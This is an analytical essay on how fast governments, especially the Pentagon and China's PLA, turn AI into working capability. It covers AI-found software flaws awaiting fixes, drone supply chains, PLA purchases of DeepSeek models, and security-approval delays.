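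Only 37% of respondents in the McKinsey survey said AI had affected their organisation's operating profit at all (Estrada, 2026, *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets done*). That share had not changed in a year, although eight in ten of the respondents who used AI said it made them more productive (ZDNet Korea, 2026). Over the same year, the share of respondents at large organisations who said they were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

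Profit is an imperfect measure of what a state wants from its industries. If every maker of artillery shells uses AI to cut its costs by 5%, competition may force them to pass the whole saving on to the buyer, and no company's profit will rise. A company can also raise its profit by cutting customer service staff, which doesn't increase the supply of shells. Productivity is a closer measure, but the evidence on it is no more encouraging. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Most of that period came before capable agents. The executives expected AI to raise productivity over the next three years, but only by 1.4% on average. *Artificial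 Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also found only a small effect on US productivity so far, and noted that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

These figures fit the slow history of electrification, but they don't show how long companies will take to reorganise this time.

### Where a software flaw waits

Computing companies are among the heaviest users of AI, and it has made their search for security flaws much faster. Under Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself, which volunteers often maintain and which companies and governments everywhere build on.

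One of the flaws Mythos found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate that a device checks to make sure it has reached a real bank or email provider. To close a flaw like this, someone has to reproduce it, confirm it's real and write a report. The software's maintainers then write and release a fix. For a library such as wolfSSL, each manufacturer also has to build the fix into an update for its own devices, and the owners have to install it.

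Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the flaws its models find in open-source software:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fix released | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Not known |

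The largest group of findings is still waiting for someone to check them. Confirmed flaws can wait too. Only 1,862 of the reports went through the outside firms, which leaves as many as 4,100 confirmed findings unreported, though some duplicate flaws the maintainers already knew about. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. This is faster but leaves the maintainers to work out which findings are real.

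Maintainers are still fixing the flaws Anthropic reports, but only about one in eight has a fix, even on the higher of two counts. That count, from the Glasswing dashboard, includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). It rose by about 208 in two months, from 421 in early September (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026) to 629. The lower count comes from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who reviewed Anthropic's public list in November and included only entries with the status "fixed". He counted 217 of these and 4,866 more flaws reported to maintainers, and concluded that fixing had stalled because he found only 15 new fixes since September (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

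The backlog is also less dangerous than its size suggests. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical severity and the maintainers only 51.3%, Garrity found. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 of them by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in making them seem dangerous, but its low count of exploited flaws runs against that interest.

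Software flaws can be fixed much faster when one company owns the code and employs the people who maintain it. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that companies had used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. At that point, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average probably leaves out those still unpatched, which may be the hardest to fix.

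Then users have to install the patch. Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, 2026). The data came from February 2026, before Glasswing, so the times may have changed. Attackers are much quicker, and start using 71% of the flaws they exploit within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026).

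So a state can attack with a model's hacking ability much sooner than it can protect its own industry, where thousands of companies have to update their software. The Moody's report also cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the most advanced models at hacking. If the gap is four months, the 107 days it typically takes to install a patch would use up most of the defenders' head start, not counting the time needed to check and report the flaw and write the patch.

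### Parts, wages and engines

Software companies can use AI to write the fix, but a drone factory also needs motors, batteries and assembly workers, and the United States is short of all three at the prices its rivals pay. Steckler reports that Chinese drones make up 90% of the US commercial market, so American makers of cheap parts have had few customers at home. One manufacturer told him that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" than elsewhere because US rules restrict Chinese components in weapons. That figure comes from one company and may be an extreme case, but a better AI model wouldn't remove the restriction. Despite the restriction, many drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers.

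Labour is the other large cost. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000. An American factory would have to cut the hours of work in each drone by about 90% to match the Ukrainian company's labour cost. A chatbot that helps engineers with their paperwork won't save that much labour, though robots might eventually.

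Some of the parts that military suppliers need are scarce at any price. Austin Gray of Blue Water Autonomy, a startup that builds uncrewed ships, said that certain electronic components for motors have only two or three suppliers in the world, often none of them American. His company also competes for engines with the builders of AI data centres, because Caterpillar makes the same engines for ships and for the data centres' backup generators. The AI boom is therefore slowing part of the industry that the military needs in order to use AI in the field. Data centres are probably competing with military projects for construction workers too. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman Sachs economists estimate that construction jobs exposed to data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the wider trend in building work. Some of these workers, such as electricians and steelworkers, could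 otherwise be building factories for the military.

Suppose an uncrewed ship takes 18 months from order to delivery: three months of design, a year's wait for an engine, then three months of assembly. If AI halves the design time, the ship arrives six weeks sooner. Saving more time requires another engine line, and an engine maker will want assurance that orders will last before building one. According to Steckler, defence technology companies complain that Congress makes this hard by relying on short-term budgets. Here the government's power as a buyer matters more than any AI model, because a contract for several years of engines would give a supplier a reason to expand.

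Buying from allies may be faster still. A fibre-optic drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British-based partner Skycutter won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake. It scored 99.3 out of 100, over ten points ahead of the runner-up, on criteria that included ease of use and speed of production. But Ukraine still uses some Chinese parts too, so buying there leaves the US indirectly dependent on China.

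### The Genesis Mission

The US government's most ambitious attempt to bring AI into industry through its laboratories is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy must connect the supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories of its 17 national laboratories with AI models. The order lists fields including manufacturing, critical materials, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The department says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and engineering within a decade.

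In its first month, the mission produced mainly agreements. By 18 December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, had signed up to work with the department. This corresponds to the access stage described for the Pentagon. The order gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the system on at least one scientific problem. Even a successful demonstration would show only that researchers can use the system, and companies would still be some way from making something with the result.

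Rare earths are an example of how long the steps after a discovery might take. Suppose researchers use an AI model to design a magnet for drone motors that needs no rare earths from China, and a robotic laboratory makes and tests a sample within weeks. A company then has to find out whether it can make the magnet by the tonne at a tolerable price. Motor makers have to redesign their motors around it, and the military has to test the drones again. The national laboratories can shorten the search for the material and lend equipment and expertise for some of the later tests, but a company still has to decide that the market justifies building a new factory.

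## Do China and other states put AI to use faster?

Many American defence writers think China can move AI from private companies into its armed forces faster than the United States. They usually credit *military-civil fusion*, a policy that President Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping has since expanded. It aims to open military contracts to civilian firms and let the armed forces use civilian technology.

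The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, makes the strongest claim that China puts AI to use faster: "China can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow." Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, accepts that American models are better but thinks China's institutions help it put inventions to use sooner. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, describes "tight integration" between Chinese AI companies and the military. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) makes a similar argument but concedes that it rests on deduction, because outsiders can't see how China's institutions work.

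The other three also mostly describe the policy's goals. Purchasing records are better evidence because they list the buyers, sellers and sometimes deadlines.

### Who wins the contracts?

Newer private firms do sell AI to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and looks most closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. The companies reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts in total, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions did.

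But the state-owned companies won larger contracts, worth $747,340 on average, compared with $170,048 for the private ones. Only one private company, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20 contracts, while the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90. State-owned companies also still have protection from competition for major weapons. Sichuan Tengden, a private company, did sell the PLA a complete combat drone, one of the first known sales of this kind, but it had ties to the state. Its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments had invested in it.

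The Chinese awards with a stated value total $535.5 million over two years. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its Maven contract alone by $795 million. The comparison is rough because the Pentagon may not spend up to the ceiling, about a quarter of the Chinese awards have no stated value, and classified contracts don't appear. Still, the PLA's public AI purchases look modest.

McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fusion policy brought in the private suppliers. China's civilian technology industry grew enormously over the same years, and the army might well have bought speech recognition software from iFlytek Digital without the policy.

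The PLA also has to look for willing suppliers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Many were surprisingly specific about sensitive work such as cyber operations, probably because the PLA wanted to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry. It wouldn't need to advertise in this way if it could put any company to work immediately.

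The requests do show haste. They often gave suppliers three to six months from signing the contract to finish the project, while OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement with the Pentagon originally ran for a year. But Probasco and colleagues can't tell which suppliers met their deadlines or whether soldiers now use the results. The small budgets suggest that many projects were experiments from which the PLA expected little. Many requests also excluded companies less than three years old, which is odd if the PLA was in a hurry to buy AI.

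### DeepSeek in the records

The best evidence for the common claim that China puts AI to use faster is how quickly the PLA took up models from DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that released R1 in January 2025. By 23 March, about two months later, the South China Morning Post was reporting that the PLA used DeepSeek's latest models in non-combat roles, according to FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). Claude 3.5 took 140 days to reach a secret US environment in 2024, although the PLA may have first used DeepSeek's models on much less sensitive systems.

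FDD, a Washington think tank, credits the fusion policy. But the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* describes ports and city governments, which aren't part of the military, adopting generative AI within the same two months. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek's models were good, free to download and Chinese.

Requests from October 2024 to July 2026 show what the PLA wanted from DeepSeek and other Chinese models. Those below come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and from a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, which IANS summarised in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

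| Date of request | What the PLA wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range that works with DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system for translation, document writing and flight path analysis | McFaul and Bresnick |
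| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system, able to run Qwen and DeepSeek | IANS |
| May 2026 | Comments on running four model families on an internal network, to build software and agents | IANS |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records | IANS |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber training range | IANS |

In both cyber range notices, the PLA requests "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". They may be the same notice with conflicting dates. If they are separate, part of the PLA was still seeking this capability 16 months after the same part or another first requested it.

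The May 2026 request, the most useful for comparison, shows that at least one PLA organisation was still collecting comments on how to run models and build agents on a network with no internet connection. The Pentagon was at a similar point four months later, when it still planned to extend its general chatbot to secret networks. On this narrow evidence, neither side was clearly ahead.

It is also hard to say how common such requests are. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents naming DeepSeek over six months. Taiwan News reports that Reuters counted about a dozen tenders in 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders seen by the Jamestown Foundation, which published Cheung and Lau's paper. The PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so either count is a tiny share.

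### What open weights change

DeepSeek, Alibaba and most other Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. An army can therefore skip most of the first stage of adoption. It doesn't need to sign a contract with the lab or negotiate with it over autonomous weapons, and the lab can't watch how soldiers use the model or switch it off. American companies benefit in the same way. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support, and told the House investigators that it had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

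Open weights can also let the PLA use a model whose developer is barred from bidding under its rules. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so a three-year rule would have kept it out of many early bids. But an older firm with the right paperwork can bid instead, download DeepSeek's weights, install them on a military network and connect them to the unit's files. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau found, and they seem to do for the PLA roughly what Palantir did with Claude.

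The army still has to supply its own computing power, as Dotterrer points out. The laboratory that asked for 16 H100 chips in May 2025 wanted them for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, about a tenth of the size of the full R1. It may have chosen the smaller model because its research needed nothing larger, or because it was short of chips. US export controls covered the H100, so the laboratory may never have got the chips it asked for. One of the largest DeepSeek-related contracts went to 100 Trust, a private company that sells servers built mainly on Huawei's chips.

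A military also needs engineers to put a model to use. When a model keeps misreading a certain kind of report, the Pentagon can ask lab staff with security clearances for help. A PLA unit that downloaded its model has to find the fault itself or pay a contractor who didn't train the model either. Anthropic engineers work at the NSA, which suggests that this help can be valuable even to an agency full of specialists.

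The Pentagon can also use open models and wants to, but the best ones are Chinese, and Congress has barred it from using DeepSeek. The House report finds that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance. So the PLA can download many of China's best models, while the Pentagon has to negotiate for access to the best American ones, which are some months ahead of the Chinese models.

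This advantage depends on the labs continuing to publish their models. *Two Loops* (Luong, March 2026) described China as fully committed to openness, partly because wide use helps its labs improve their models. If the labs kept their best models private, the PLA would need their cooperation, though it may already have some. The House committees report that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits were a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but their published report doesn't describe what the visitors discussed.

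The PLA's researchers also draw on closed American models. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Training on outputs gives a system some of the original model's abilities without the lab's consent, though the researchers still have to train and run their own model.

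### What Chinese military researchers complain about

Chinese military researchers describe problems that Pentagon officials would recognise. Cheung and Lau cite experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy who say that R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles. A smaller model fits better but reasons less well, and sometimes recommends attacking too aggressively. Evaluators at defence research institutes found that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain, and that the tests were too small to be reliable. Others worry that an enemy could download an open model and study its code for weaknesses.

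Even institutions that support DeepSeek want it to pass military-grade verification before it is used. The PLA evidently has some equivalent of the Pentagon's security and testing reviews, and not all of its researchers want to skip them. How long verification takes isn't public.

The PLA's doubts about its own officers could speed up AI adoption or slow it down. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees AI decision tools partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Its leaders therefore have a stronger reason than American leaders to want such tools, but its officers may also have more reason to fear them. For years the PLA has promised in its newspaper that AI won't replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep this promise. If officers doubt it too, they may resist AI much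 as US Army aviators resisted drones.

### AI Plus

Unlike the US government, China's government has set targets for AI adoption across the whole economy. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published the "AI Plus" policy, which covers six areas including industry, science and public administration. The policy calls for more than 70% uptake of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

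The policy doesn't specify how to measure uptake. A ministry could claim success by giving every official a chatbot, and a factory could do so by buying machines with AI features it never uses. Such measures can overstate regular use. Most people who have tried the GenAI.mil portal, for example, don't use AI every day. Local officials who have to report progress to Beijing may also be tempted to inflate their numbers.

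Personal use of generative AI in China was already high before the policy. The country's official internet survey counted 515 million users in June 2025, about 37% of the population. That figure covers people trying chatbots and doesn't measure whether companies are reorganising their work.

Early use in public offices appears to have been shallow. Cheung and Lau reported in October 2025 that most police uses of DeepSeek were still pilots, and that officers mainly used it for drafting documents and other basic tasks. The Jamestown Foundation adds that many parts of China lack the computing power and energy to run AI for government services, so an office that buys a model to meet a target may still be unable to run it.

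### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine has no frontier lab, yet Ruzic describes its military AI system as the fastest-adapting in the world. Brave1, a Ukrainian programme for defence technology, moves drones, image recognition and electronic warfare equipment into combat within weeks. Charities raise money for a unit's specific needs within days. Developers work close to the units that use their software and update it under fire.

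Suppose a drone crew finds that its software loses target vehicles when they drive under trees. The crew reports this to the developer that evening, with video. The developer retrains the software, and within days the crew can see whether its drones hit more vehicles. A Pentagon analyst whose chatbot writes a poor summary may have nobody to tell, and it could take months to find out whether the summary mattered.

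By early 2025, Ukrainian forces had begun deploying the Bumblebee, a drone that can steer itself through the last part of an attack. The drone, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by that spring.

Russia adapts about as quickly as Ukraine, despite having a very different political system. When operators of its Lancet attack drone report a problem, such as short range or weak communications, the manufacturer responds within weeks, Ruzic writes. War therefore explains this speed better than the form of government does. Ruzic thinks other countries can copy parts of Ukraine's system, such as putting engineers with units, but not the tolerance for risk that comes from fighting for survival.

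These are mostly small, specialised models on cheap drones. A crew can judge a model in an afternoon and throw it away if it fails. Neither country's record is much help in estimating how long it takes to connect a frontier model to secret files.

### Britain's borrowed models

Britain relies mainly on American labs for frontier models, so its lag depends partly on decisions in Washington. British intelligence reportedly had Mythos about as early as the NSA did. But in September 2026 the labs were reportedly holding back newer models from British testers because of a US request that Washington has since dropped. Reforming British procurement would not have brought those models sooner.

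Britain could download open models instead, but the best are Chinese, and the House report warns that their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. Or it could support a national lab, as France does with Mistral. This gives the French state a supplier that Washington can't cut off, but Mistral's models have been weaker than the best American ones. A government might reasonably accept weaker models for routine work and still want an American model for hacking or intelligence.

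Britain's purchasing is also slow. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, wants to cut procurement times for military equipment in general from six years to two, according to Ruzic. Even in two years, labs would release several generations of frontier models. But the same government can move much faster when it is supplying a war. British drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025.

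People can use AI widely in a country without a leading lab. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts adoption at 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, against 28% in the United States. These figures cover civilian use, but they fit Ding's argument that inventing a technology and spreading it are different strengths.

### Politics, war and secrecy

China's political system probably removes one source of delay, which is a lab's ability to resist the military. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, sued, and won one of its two cases. It is hard to imagine a Chinese lab doing the same to the PLA. But the system also protects state-owned companies from competition and leaves the PLA's leaders distrustful of their own officers, both of which could slow adoption. Open weights may matter more than any of this, and they don't require a one-party state. American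 labs have published models too, and could publish their best ones.

China also lacks the recent combat experience that seems to make Ukraine and Russia fast. It hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its soldiers can't tell suppliers what failed in battle last week. Exercises can replace some of that experience, but they put less pressure on suppliers.

Nobody outside China can calculate the PLA's conversion lag from public sources. Unlike the Pentagon, the PLA doesn't publish user numbers for its AI systems, and the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. McFaul and Bresnick have read thousands of these documents and have little doubt that the PLA is moving quickly, but they say the documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. The same documents could come from an army in which hundreds of units use DeepSeek every day or one in which a few dozen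 pilots never spread.

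## Will more capable AI shorten the delay?

More capable AI could shorten the delay by needing less integration, much as an experienced employee needs less help than a trainee. It could also do some of the adoption work, such as writing the documents for a security review. How much time this saves depends on how much of the delay is spent working rather than waiting for someone with the authority to decide.

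### Aschenbrenner's remote worker

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that the chatbots of the time were hard to put to use because they didn't know the organisation using them, couldn't work on one problem for long and couldn't operate a computer. He called a model without these limits a "drop-in remote worker". It would read the shared files, message its colleagues and work independently for weeks to finish a project. He expected such models by the end of 2027.

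He wrote that models between the chatbot and the remote worker would take "tons of schlep", or tedious work, to build into an organisation, while the remote worker would be "dramatically easier to integrate". That work might take longer than the improvements in AI, in which case organisations would still be fitting in the weaker models when the remote worker arrived, and much of the economic benefit would come in a jump.

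If this is right, a government that is slow to adopt AI loses less than it seems to. An agency that spends two years connecting chatbots to its databases would waste much of that work, and one that waited could catch up quickly.

Aschenbrenner conceded that regulation or society's choices could slow the use of AI in fields such as medicine and law. His claim also covers only jobs that people can do remotely. A model could do some of the work on classified networks, but only after someone got it approved and installed there.

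### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, getting people to use the products, and adapting firms, norms and laws. Because each of these steps has its own speed limit, they expect the largest effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

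One of their reasons is that much of what an organisation knows has never been written down, so a model can't read it and may have to learn it separately in each workplace. Another is that testing takes time where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a hospital software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A capable AI reviewer might catch that particular mistake today, but hospitals would still want to see the corrected tool work on patients.

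Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on a historical comparison with the slow electrification of factories. This comparison is weaker because AI can help an office redesign its own procedures, whereas a dynamo couldn't help draw up the new floor plan a factory needed.

### What has happened since

In a later conversation published by O'Reilly, Narayanan again said that adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations find new ways to work. But according to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, he also said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

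The Pentagon's experience is a poor test of whether more capable AI will shorten the delay. The agents on GenAI.mil couldn't send an email because nobody had connected them to the email system, so this failure is weak evidence about what the models could do.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, thinks they underestimate how fast AI is spreading. The reader points to AI companies' revenue, which has grown at some of the fastest rates ever, but concedes that some customers may rarely use the chatbot they pay for.

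Revenue is also where Aschenbrenner's forecasts have done worst. He predicted that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a check of his forecasts that Claude largely carried out, put the best figure at $60 billion in March. One commenter there, who keeps a separate scorecard, rates his predictions about AI capabilities and investment as on track. We would expect this pattern if AI improved as fast as he thought but organisations took longer to put it to use. Still, the March figure was within a factor of two of his forecast, with a few months to go.

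Maven's history supports part of each view. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption will stay slow where mistakes have very serious consequences, yet the military was using Claude for targeting in a war about 16 months after the model reached a secret network. But Claude was useful there because of years of earlier work on Maven. Aschenbrenner expected better AI to make much of that kind of work unnecessary.

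AI can spread quickly when nobody's job has to change. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian startup, sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%. A pilot still flies the drone, so a unit can add the module without reorganising.

### Which parts of adoption can AI do?

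| Part of adoption | Work AI can do | What people still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Draft requirements and compare offers | Money, legal authority and terms of use |
| Security approval | Fill in documents, find earlier evidence, attack a test copy | Whether to accept the risk |
| Connection to data | Write code, clean and label records | Who may see the data |
| Computing | Help existing chips do more | Secure buildings, power and new chips |
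| Clearances | Search records and flag problems | Whether to trust the person |
| Training | Write lessons and answer questions | Staff time and trust in the tool |

Even the work AI can do may need new rules first. The Pentagon's guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect only on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

Security approval is the best-studied part of the delay. In *Outpaced*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) points out that outside contractors can assess a system's risk but only a government official can accept it. For a company new to government, much of the delay comes before anyone starts the paperwork, while the program looks for an official who has authority over its system and time to review it. The Department of the Air Force alone has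 had more than two dozen such officials, with no central directory, and at least one Pentagon program found a backlog of more than a year.

The program then has to find out what that official wants, which may be on a website it isn't allowed to open. A cybersecurity firm reviewed 20 of its own projects and found that approval took up to 36 months, and that waiting for logins or access delayed more than half of them.

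AI could probably match a program to the right official in minutes if the government published a list of who can approve what, as Carroll recommends. Without a list, the program manager has to ask around.

### How much time has AI saved so far?

The most detailed before-and-after account is *AI in Action*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. It describes how the time for one security approval fell from over three months to one month. Gus Borjas, an adviser, saved that time by searching more than 100,000 pages by hand for components that the agency had already approved in other systems. CMS then built AI to find reusable passages, which experts check and finish. This should let many more of its 250-plus systems benefit, since the advisers had no time to repeat such a search for each one. CMS doesn't give an approval time for the AI version.

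Other large savings also had causes besides AI. An Agriculture Department official said the federal average was 210 days and the department had cut some approvals to two months, mainly through policy changes, according to MeriTalk's *OMB, NIST Push Changes to Speed ATO Approvals Across Agencies*. Wills (2026) reports in *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* that Army Cyber Command cut approval from months to a couple of hours with a shared platform for building software. The Marine Corps' approving official now decides within 24 hours with the help of automation, according to ExecutiveGov, but that figure seems to exclude the time spent preparing the documents.

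According to Carroll, a newcomer shouldn't expect such times, because nearly all claims of approval "in a day" concern programs that already know the approving official and have automated their security checks. Software designed for a platform the government has already approved can also inherit more than 80% of the required security measures.

The agency that runs background checks for security clearances said in June 2026 that AI was taking parts of the process from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026). The AI makes many small decisions and passes the result to a person, so a whole clearance may still take longer. The agency has also struggled with ordinary software. GAO (2026) told Congress that the agency's new system for managing investigations was due in 2019, and that the agency paused development in 2024 to rethink it.

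Progress at the Pentagon has been slower than officials promised. In April 2025 the acting chief information officer announced a fast-track process that would use AI to "radically shorten" software approvals, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later said that approval could still take two years and that the department was testing AI agents to write the compliance documents, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*.

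The Army opened its own service, Project Gatekeeper, on 23 October 2026. A company submits its code, and automated tests check it against the Army's standards almost at once (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). The Army plans to add frontier AI models but has not yet done so. Companies can test their code before they bid for a contract instead of after they win one, which may save the most time. At launch, however, using the service required a Pentagon access card, which many newcomers won't have.

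### A 12-month delay with faster AI

Suppose an agency takes 12 months to put a new model to use. It spends five months on work that AI can do ten times faster, such as documents, code and data cleaning, and seven waiting for decisions, access and chips. These numbers are illustrative. Carroll looked for government data on how long each stage of security approval takes and found none.

If AI does five months of the work ten times faster and the other seven months don't change, the delay falls from 12 months to 7.5, which makes adoption only 1.6 times faster. In general, if AI does *a* months of the work *s* times faster and the remaining *h* months don't change, the new delay is *h* + *a*/*s*.

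| Change | AI's part (months) | The rest (months) | Total delay (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| AI works 10 times faster | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| AI works 100 times faster | 0.05 | 7 | 7.05 | 1.7 |
| 10 times faster, and AI takes over three more months of the process | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 times faster, and the agency halves the rest | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |

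Going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster saves less than two more weeks. Even if Aschenbrenner's remote worker needed no integration, the agency would still wait seven months. The agency would save much more time by changing its own rules. For example, publishing the list of approving officials would let AI replace weeks of asking around with a search.

Officials could also decide in advance which risks they will accept. Breaking Defense reported that Doug Cossa, while chief information officer for the intelligence agencies, told the Billington cybersecurity conference about a planned "espresso ATO". Software that met a minimum set of security measures would automatically get its authorization to operate (ATO). People would still set the standard, but they wouldn't have to review every program.

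AI may speed up the labs as well. If they release a better model every four months, a 7.5-month delay leaves the agency about two generations behind instead of three. If they start releasing one every two months, the same delay leaves the agency almost four generations behind, even though it has cut its delay by more than a third.

### Agents need more chips and more checks

More capable AI can also lengthen parts of the delay. Harper reported that Stanley said AI "is getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because the department is short of computing power.

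A rough calculation shows that agents could quickly make this worse. Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a 40-hour week of work comes to 240,000 tokens. In its first months, GenAI.mil received about 350,000 prompts a day. If the average answer was 300 tokens long, the portal generated about 105 million tokens a day, or about as many as 440 agents would generate if each did a week's work. If 500 of the portal's half a million heavy users each gave an agent a week's work on the same day, they would more than double its output. Real agents may use far more or fewer tokens, but the department would need many more chips to give every heavy user an agent.

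Agents also fit badly with the way the government approves software. An authorization to operate covers particular people using particular technology for a particular mission, and Carroll writes that using the same software for another mission currently takes a separate authorization. That works for a payroll program, which has one use, but agents are appealing because they can do almost any job. An agent that both orders spare parts and summarises raw intelligence could need a separate approval for each.

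An AI agent also gives reviewers more to check, because its mistakes can do harm directly. If this added two months of testing to the 12-month example, the delay with AI would be 9.5 months, a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

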